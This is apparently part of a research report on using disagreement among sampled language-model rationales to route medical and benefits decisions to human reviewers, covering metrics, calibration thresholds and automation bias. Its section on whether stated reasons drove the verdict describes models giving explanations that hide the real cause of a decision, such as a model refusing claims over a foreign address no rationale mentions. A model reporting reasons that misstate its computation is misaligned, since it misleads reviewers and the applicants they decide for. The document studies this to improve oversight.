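$$\text{align}(r,s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the probability that } r \text{ and } s \text{ contradict each other exceeds a threshold}\\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_r,\mathbf{e}_s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

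Here $\mathbf{e}_r$ is the embedding of step $r$. Each step keeps the score of its best match in the other rationale. For agents $i$ and $j$ with $K_i$ and $K_j$ steps, the score is

$$\text{CARA}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}\max_{l}\,\text{align}(r_i^k,r_j^l)+\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{l}\max_{k}\,\text{align}(r_i^k,r_j^l)\right]$$

The program averages this over all pairs of agents and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang also report two components separately, similarity, which uses only the cosines, and the contradiction rate, which is the share of steps whose best match is a contradiction. Under the formula as written, a step counts as contradictory only if it contradicts every step of the other rationale, because a single compatible step would be a better match. Contradictions among the three accounts of atropine could therefore go undetected, since each account presumably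 includes a step recommending the drug.

Their structured format, the Grounded Debate Protocol, requires each agent to state a claim and name the medical fact that supports it. If the agents then debate, each must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by another agent. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 MedQA questions and on 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, another set of medical questions.

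| Prompt and stage | MedQA similarity | MedQA contradiction rate | MedThink similarity | MedThink contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free format, before debate | 0.801 | 0.104 | 0.801 | 0.144 |
| Free format, after debate | 0.787 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.054 |
| Structured format, before debate | 0.835 | 0.117 | 0.836 | 0.137 |
| Structured format, after debate | 0.912 | 0.098 | 0.914 | 0.127 |

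The results before debate isolate the effect of format, because no agent has yet seen another's answer. On MedQA, the structured format alone raised the CARA score by 0.62 standard deviations. Wang and Yang conclude that much of the apparent misalignment comes from loosely specified output rather than real differences in reasoning. The contradiction rate supports this conclusion, since it hardly changed with the format.

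In free format, 23 of the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment after debate on MedQA had different but compatible reasons, as did 18 on MedThink. With the structured format, none did, and cases in which the agents cited conflicting facts rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink. The structure seems to remove harmless variety and bring out contradictions, which a reviewer would want to see.

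Making the reasons more similar did not make the answers more accurate. After structured debate, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than after free debate on both question sets, and 6.0 points lower with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions, though none of these differences was statistically significant. An agency could therefore halve its divergence scores by rewriting a prompt and still make as many wrong decisions as before.

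Some of the gain in similarity may also come from shared vocabulary. Removing the field labels from the text reduced the overall effect by only 6–10%, but agents that must respond to each other's claims will also repeat them. Medically trained raters' scores for 50 pairs of rationales had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with CARA, partly because all 50 pairs scored high.

An agency can control the format fairly easily. It can fix the template and instructions, tell the model to give in each sample the condition the applicant fails and the line in the file that shows it, and treat any later change to the prompt like a change of model.

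### Debate between samples

Free-format debate made the agents' rationales contradict each other less but also made them slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. Agents drop disputed steps without replacing them with shared reasons, and some adopt the majority's answer without giving any reasons. On 100 MedThink questions, 5.0% of the agents in the majority after free-format debate gave no reasoning step that the program could extract, compared with 0.3% in the structured format.

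The fall in contradictions is less certain than it looks in the table. Debate left 15.2% of the MedQA questions without a majority answer, up from 0.4%, and CARA excludes those questions, which are probably the harder ones. If each of them counts as a complete contradiction, the rate after debate is 0.182, higher than the 0.108 for three agents that voted independently. That assumption is extreme, so it is unknown whether debate raised or lowered the rate. The loss of similarity was negligible on MedQA. On MedThink, the CARA score after debate was lower than that of independent agents, by 0.30 standard deviations with Qwen and 1.32 with Llama.

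The proposal can avoid this problem by scoring the rationales before any sample has seen another. The medical system that repeated its vote until the samples agreed had the same problem with its verdicts, and there too the first round was the most informative.

### Length

Models write longer rationales for harder cases and make more mistakes on them. A longer rationale also has more steps at which two samples can differ. A divergence score might therefore predict errors only because it measures length indirectly. If so, the agency could count the words in one answer instead of generating the other seven.

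Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, tested whether harder moderation decisions lead to longer reasoning. Given pairs of synthetic posts, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose the post more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. In the pairs designed to be hard, both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, so a slur couldn't settle the choice. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning tokens.

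When Davidson averaged results within each of the 28 combinations of slurs, a model's reasoning length correlated with human decision time at 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. Individual response times are noisy, and even a predictor that captured the main effects of everything the experiment varied would reach only about 0.26. Reasoning length is therefore better at showing which kinds of post are difficult than at picking out individual difficult posts.

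The content of the reasoning also changed. Three raters coded 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Summaries for pairs with matching slurs mentioned the posts' topic 95% of the time, compared with 78% for other pairs, and mentioned likes and replies more often. When the obvious reason for a decision is missing, a model relies on secondary ones, which probably makes repeated samples vary more. Divergence would then indicate a close call, which helps in choosing posts to review but doesn't necessarily mean the decision is wrong.

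In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the predictive power of common uncertainty scores comes from response length. They ran three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, sorted the responses into ten groups by length, and computed the AUROC within each group so that they compared only responses of similar length.

| Score | AUROC | AUROC at matched length |
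|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy, ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR, five passes through the model | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |

Length alone predicted errors slightly better than semantic entropy over ten samples, but it lost nearly all its predictive power at matched length. Semantic entropy lost only 0.018. TokUR, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the token probabilities respond, lost 0.094 and fell behind semantic entropy. Agreement among answers therefore contains information about error beyond length. Braun and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of agreement among rationales, which probably depends more on length because each added step is another chance to differ.

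In other studies, the link between length and error varies by task. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, Liu found an AUROC of 0.849 for length alone, compared with 0.724 for token entropy, but length did not predict errors on factual questions. For multi-agent systems, *UMAS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.663 for length, which falls to 0.560 within groups of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that the scores it compared did not consistently depend on length, even on a dataset where the rate of invented content rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's responses to 0.85 in the longest.

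An agency can easily check for an effect of length, since it already has the text. It can compare cases of similar length, or fit a regression on length and see whether adding divergence improves the prediction. The medical study by Wang, Wang and Yang gives some reason for optimism, because its rationale features depended much less on difficulty than the other features did, but that comparison did not focus on length.

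### Sampling temperature

Temperature sets how much the samples vary, and studies have found that different settings make that variation most informative. Kuhn and colleagues found 0.5 best for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested models that choose which software function to run. There, a temperature of 0.5 lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.09 compared with 1.0, while 1.5 raised it by up to 0.04. Higher temperatures undid that gain.

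*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, all samples generally fell into one group on fewer questions, but the AUROC did not rise consistently because some of the added variety was unrelated to error. In Liu's tests on 50 questions, all the answers fell into one group 62% of the time at 0.3 and still 38% of the time at 1.5, so raising the temperature removes only part of the uniformity. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also found no consistent trend with temperature. Its warning signal split cases into groups whose accuracy differed by 23.1 points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0.

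The agency may not be able to fix the temperature at a value chosen on its calibration set, because some models ignore or restrict the setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), its reasoning model accepts a temperature without an error message and then ignores it. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to run at a temperature of 1 while all the other models ran at zero. Comparing models on the same prompt can therefore mix different temperatures.

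### Whether the stated reasons drove the verdict

Even if the agency controls all of this, the rationales may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. A model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing guarantees that this text is accurate.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* provides fairly direct evidence that a model's reasoning can stay nearly the same when its answer changes. It compares the reasoning behind opposite answers that one model gave to the same question under two prompting conditions. The texts were still 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer. In one case, both chains of reasoning contain the same facts about a Japanese astronomer who taught guitar and co-discovered a comet in 1965, but they end in different conclusions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. For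 the others, the stated reasons showed almost no sign of what caused the change, so a measure of rationale divergence would have missed it.

Davidson answers a similar objection about length by pointing out that reasoning doesn't have to be faithful for its length to track difficulty. The same reply works for divergence. To predict errors, a divergence score only has to be higher, on average, when the verdict is wrong. The agency can check this on cases with known outcomes without assuming the rationales are faithful.

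The proposal depends on some rationales being unfaithful, because it assumes that reasons invented after the verdict will vary across samples. But this link between variation and error can disappear without anyone noticing. If the next version of the model invents the same reason every time, its wrong verdicts will have low disagreement scores, and the agency will find out only by testing again.

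Disagreement can be associated with error without showing a reviewer what went wrong. Suppose the model refuses the woman's claim because her file includes a foreign address, and none of the eight rationales mentions it. The caseworker checks the four stated grounds against the file, finds that she meets every condition, and grants the claim. Even unfaithful rationales can be useful as a list of claims to check, as they were here. But they led the caseworker to believe that the model had misread her savings or her certificate, and the model will go on refusing people with foreign addresses.

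Wawer and Chudziak's four-state method uses the rationales to decide whether a split vote needs a person or more context. This assumes that the rationales describe why the runs disagreed. If they don't, the states could still predict human disagreement, but there would be little reason to trust the choice between a person and more context.

An alternative to relying on written reasons is to examine the model's internal state. Braun and colleagues argue that a single score does not show where in the reasoning the doubt arose. Their method reads the hidden state at each token and rates it for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the method rated the words about what Shakespeare never specified mainly as missing information, and those about Hamlet's love and cruelty as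 conflicting evidence. Adding one of these signals to the hidden state made models hesitate even on simple questions, which suggests that the signals affect the output. The same can't be assumed of a written rationale. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Braun and colleagues did not test whether seeing the ratings makes a reviewer more likely to find the mistake.

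## Deciding which cases go to human review

A rationale divergence score has no effect until an organisation acts on it. The organisation has to choose a threshold, send the cases above it to a person, pay for those reviews and accept the errors among the cases it decides automatically. For example, Qwen3-8B gave a unanimous verdict on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those verdicts were wrong. Because the vote was unanimous on all of them, it can't be used to decide which to review first.

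### What a limited number of reviews can find

Suppose a hospital can pay a clinician to check 20% of these verdicts, or 149. If the hospital picks them at random, about 20 will be wrong. If it picks them by a score, the number depends on how well the score ranks wrong verdicts above right ones. The AUROC alone doesn't determine this number, because two scores with the same AUROC can place different numbers of wrong verdicts in the top 20%.

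The estimates below are therefore an illustration, not a measurement. They assume that the scores of right verdicts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the scores of wrong verdicts follow another of equal variance, shifted upwards. The shift, in standard deviations, is

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. An AUROC of 0.587, the figure for rationale agreement in the medical study, gives a shift of 0.31. The hospital sets the threshold $t$ so that 149 scores lie above it:

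$$100\,[1-\Phi(t-d)]+646\,[1-\Phi(t)]=149$$

The solution is $t\approx 0.89$, which puts 121 right verdicts above the threshold, along with the estimated 28 wrong ones from earlier. The same calculation gives these figures for other signals.

| Signal | AUROC | Errors found in 149 reviews | Error rate among the other 597 | Reviews needed to find half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 20 | 13.4% | 373 |
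| Rationale agreement | 0.587 | 28 | 12.1% | 294 |
| Counter-evidence test | 0.642 | 34 | 11.1% | 246 |
| Both | 0.685 | 39 | 10.2% | 210 |
| Both, with log-probability | 0.730 | 45 | 9.2% | 175 |

A clinician checking verdicts at random would need to read 209 to find 28 errors, so rationale agreement saves 60 reviews. The best combination saves 187, but it still leaves 55 wrong verdicts unchecked. To find 90 of the 100 errors, the clinician would need to read 517 verdicts with that combination, or 629 with rationale agreement alone.

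Whether 149 is a sensible number of reviews depends on what an undetected error costs. Checking a verdict is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of a review. Under the same assumptions, a verdict at the 5th percentile of the rationale ranking has about an 8% chance of being wrong, and one at the 95th has about a 20% chance. The hospital should therefore check almost nothing if an error costs less than five reviews, and almost everything if it costs more than twelve. Rationale agreement affects the decision only when the cost of an error is between those two values. For the combination with an AUROC of 0.730, these chances are about 3% and 35%, so the score affects the decision over a much wider range of costs.

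### Turning a risk limit into a threshold

Many organisations would rather start from an acceptable error rate than from a number of reviews. The obvious method is to try several thresholds on a calibration set and keep the one that lets the model decide the most cases while staying under the error limit. The chosen threshold's low error rate will be partly due to luck, so the rate on new cases will be higher. When Wang, Wang and Yang tried a simple threshold of this kind on all MedQA questions with a limit of 10%, the error rate on new questions was 15.7%. Wawer and Chudziak's four-state rules for moderation also use a threshold from a calibration set and have no guarantee on errors.

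Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, worked out a safer rule for a model that may decline to answer. It samples several answers and gives each a score equal to the number of others that match it, usually with the model itself as judge. The system returns the answer with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, and abstains otherwise. The threshold is the lowest one that satisfies

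$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $L_n(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the system answers wrongly, and $\alpha$ is the limit. The added $1/(n+1)$ treats the next case as an error in advance. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the expected risk is at most $\alpha$.

The risk in this formula is the share of wrong answers among all cases, including those on which the system abstains. Selective risk counts only the cases the system decides. A system that abstains on half its cases can meet a 10% limit while 20% of its answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' definition makes the mathematics easier, because a stricter threshold can only remove answers and so never adds an error. A stricter threshold can raise or lower selective risk, since removing a right answer raises the error rate among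 the rest.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show how to get a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence. The organisation splits the calibration cases into three parts, finds a threshold for each with a slightly larger safety margin, and uses the strictest. This loosens the limit to about 2.7 times $\alpha$. The paper also discusses methods with tighter bounds.

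### Learn-then-Test

A method called Learn-then-Test handles selective risk directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, which lets them control error rates that rise and fall as the threshold changes. Wang, Wang and Yang apply it to the medical questions as follows:

1. They fix a risk limit $\alpha$, such as 15%, and accept a 5% chance that the true risk will exceed it.
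2. They take a grid of twenty thresholds. The strictest lets the system decide 5% of the calibration cases, the next 10%, and so on up to 100%.
3. For each threshold they count the decided cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $E$. They then compute the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p=\sum_{k=0}^{E}\binom{n}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k}$$

4. They compare $p$ with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Twenty thresholds in two groups of questions make 40 tests, so $p$ must be at most 0.00125. This is the Bonferroni correction, which stops a threshold from passing merely because there were many chances to pass.
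5. They use the passing threshold that decides the most cases. If none passes, every case in the group goes to a person.

The calibration set is half of the data, or 373 of the 746 unanimous verdicts. A threshold that decides 55% of them covers 205. With 15 errors among the 205, $p$ is 0.0006 and the threshold passes. With 16 it is 0.0014 and the threshold fails. The test therefore demands an observed error rate of about 7% to certify a limit of 15%, and the gap shrinks only as the calibration set grows:

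| Calibration cases decided | Most errors allowed for a 15% limit | As a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 205 | 15 | 7.3% |
| 373 | 35 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% |

A benefits agency would probably want a much lower limit. To certify a 2% limit under the same correction, it would need at least 331 calibration cases with no errors.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the Bonferroni correction loses power when the grid is large. They often prefer to test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most promising and stopping at the first failure, which requires no correction for the number of thresholds. Wang, Wang and Yang rejected this option because one wrong answer among the highest-scoring questions would end the search at once. Their calibration set is too small for it even without a wrong answer, because only 18 verdicts meet the strictest threshold, and $p$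 is still 0.054 if all 18 are right.

Wang, Wang and Yang also sort the questions into separate groups, or strata. Questions with unanimous first-round verdicts form one stratum, scored by rationale agreement plus the counter-evidence test. Questions that started with a split vote and later converged form another, scored by average agreement over the rounds. Questions that never converged all go to a clinician. The strata matter because the groups have different error rates and scores. When Wang, Wang and Yang ran the test on all questions together, no threshold passed at any limit they tried.

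### What the certified results amount to

With risk limited to 15%, the procedure let the system decide an average of 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA verdicts over 50 random splits into calibration and test halves. The observed risk on the test halves was 9.0%. Risk did not exceed the limit in any split, but the splits are not independent because all 50 reshuffle the same 746 questions.

A 15% limit is easy to meet here. The error rate among all the unanimous verdicts was 13.4%, so a system that decided every one of them would also have met it. The fall in risk from 13.4% to 9.0% is more informative. Scaled to all 746 verdicts, this result means that the system decides about 413 and gets 37 wrong, while the clinician receives the other 333, of which about 63 are wrong. A random 333 would include 45 errors. The bell-curve calculation for the same signals predicts a risk of about 8%, so the illustration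 above probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

The small calibration set explains some of those 333 referrals. The test allows 35 wrong verdicts among the 373 calibration cases, and about 50 were wrong, so it could not certify deciding everything. With roughly 4,500 calibration cases, deciding every unanimous verdict would pass the test without using a score. When Wang, Wang and Yang added 875 unanimous questions of the same kind to the calibration side, certified coverage rose from 55.3% to 89.2%. The extra coverage saves reviews but can't make the decided verdicts safer, and by the bell-curve calculation about 11% of them would be wrong.

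The larger calibration set also allowed a limit of 10%, at which the system decided 21.9% of the unanimous verdicts with an observed risk of 6.5%. This is the stronger result because 10% is below the system's starting error rate, so the score had to pick out the more reliable verdicts to meet the limit. It contradicts Wang, Wang and Yang's statement that a stratum whose starting error rate exceeds the limit gets no certified threshold. The drawback is that 78% of the unanimous verdicts go to a clinician.

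The same interpretation applies to the medical model HuatuoGPT, whose unanimous verdicts were wrong 6.2% of the time. The procedure certified 99.7% of these verdicts at the 15% error limit and 41.0% at the 10% limit, although accepting all of them would have met both limits.

A guarantee for the whole stratum may not hold for each of its parts. The table gives some of the results at the 15% limit for the questions with a specialty label.

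| Specialty | Unanimous questions | Wrong among all of them | Share decided by the system | Wrong among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | 51 | 11.8% | 52% | 4.0% |
| Cardiology | 42 | 14.3% | 70% | 9.0% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 51 | 11.8% | 66% | 14.5% |
| Emergency medicine | 42 | 26.2% | 57% | 19.1% |

Emergency medicine exceeded the limit. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the verdicts accepted using the score were wrong more often than the specialty's unanimous verdicts overall, but this is based on about six errors. Wang, Wang and Yang suggest calibrating each specialty separately once there is enough data. That would take much more data, because certifying a 15% limit under the present correction requires at least 42 error-free calibration verdicts, and the 42 emergency questions include 11 errors. A benefits agency would have the same problem with small groups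 of applicants, such as people with foreign documents.

### Computation, drift and errors that never reach a reviewer

The counter-evidence test took nearly two minutes and about 4,400 tokens per medical question, or about 24 hours of computing for 746 questions run one after another. In the illustration, the combination that includes it saves 127 more reviews than rationale agreement alone. If a review takes ten minutes, that is 21 hours of a clinician's time, so the test is probably worth running. When the model judges how well its own samples match, comparing every pair also adds calls, and their number grows with the square of the number of samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that a single prompt comparing one answer with all the others still works well.

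Every guarantee in this section assumes that calibration cases and new cases come from the same distribution. Wang, Wang and Yang could not certify any threshold when they pooled MedQA with the medical part of MMLU-Pro, where 17.7% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. They advise recalibrating whenever the mix of cases changes. Changing the model, prompt or temperature can also shift the scores, and the number of flagged cases may then double or drop to almost nothing.

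Recalibration needs fresh cases with known outcomes, but clinicians check only the flagged cases, which are a biased sample. The hospital can correct this by having clinicians also check a random sample of the cases that the system decides on its own. With a selective risk of 9%, a sample of 50 would contain four or five errors on average, and a marked rise would suggest drift.

The random sample can also expose errors that no signal flags. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among sampled answers can't reveal when a model is confident in a wrong answer. The counter-evidence test catches some of these errors, including the pneumonia diagnosis that didn't account for a week in hospital, but it missed most of the wrong unanimous verdicts. A certified threshold limits how many such errors get through, but doesn't identify which cases are wrong.

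### Whether reviewers correct the errors they receive

The calculations so far assume that a clinician who receives a wrong verdict corrects it, which experiments with doctors suggest is optimistic. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how artificial intelligence affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

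In the hospital's queue, 45 of the 149 verdicts flagged by the best combination of signals would be wrong, about the same proportion as in the mammogram study. The clinician would fix about 20 of them at the very experienced radiologists' rate of correction, and nine at the inexperienced radiologists' rate. Exam questions differ from mammograms, so the figures only indicate how much the benefit of flagging depends on the reviewer.

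The randomised trial that Wang, Wang and Yang cite tested wrong advice from an actual language model. Qazi and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning at 84.9% for the group with error-free advice and 73.3% for the group given errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three error-free cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the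 trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows how much a single wrong recommendation can mislead trained physicians. It didn't include repeated samples, so it doesn't show whether scattered reasons would have protected them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes closer. In it, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

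So a case-by-case warning can probably help, although the trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The warning also came from other models' ratings rather than from variation in one model's reasons. The researchers inserted the errors, which may make them easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes by itself. In radiology questions, models from three developers sometimes all chose the same wrong option, and a traffic light based on those models could then be green.

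Showing a reviewer the model's reasons too early may do harm. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered difficult yes/no and either/or questions with a model's help. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, 21.8% of participants answered correctly if it gave no explanation, and 17.2% if it gave one.

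The same experiment gives weak evidence in favour of showing reasons that conflict. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants were more accurate when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Each contradiction was also within one short explanation, whereas a caseworker comparing eight paragraphs would have to find contradictions across samples.

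In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), nineteen people from one university, nearly all graduate students, saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. One question was a puzzle about three women, in which Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa, who has brothers, is the youngest in hers. It asks who has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in one display open by naming Keira, which is wrong. Five of those eight then state that her brother must be younger, so a careful reader of the reasons would reject the majority answer.

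The study measured workload, trust and how human the model seemed, and found no statistically significant differences. It did not measure whether participants gave more correct answers. In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy, which would mislead them when all ten gave the same wrong answer. One participant thought that differing answers showed the model was knowledgeable, whereas the proposal depends on reviewers treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work that also found people more sensitive to the consistency of a model's responses than to their correctness.

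There is less evidence from ordinary practice, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the assessments. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed an incorrect assessment. Workload may matter more than any display. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too many cases or the text is fluent, and notes that most independent evaluations of oversight use simulated conditions.

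A search of research preprints found no trial or deployment in which reviewers in hiring, credit, benefits or content moderation saw a model's scattered reasons. Organisations may have tried this and reported it elsewhere, or not at all. Wang, Wang and Yang designed a system to give clinicians the record of dissent and the counter-evidence with each referred question, but have not tested whether clinicians find it useful.

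A benefits agency could run the missing trial with its own caseworkers. It would randomly assign flagged claims to caseworkers who see only the file, the file with one of the model's eight rationales, or the file with all eight. The trial would need enough claims with known outcomes to count the wrong refusals each group corrects and the correct refusals it overturns. A fourth group could decide from the file first and then read all eight rationales. This would let caseworkers check the stated grounds without being influenced by them in their first judgement.
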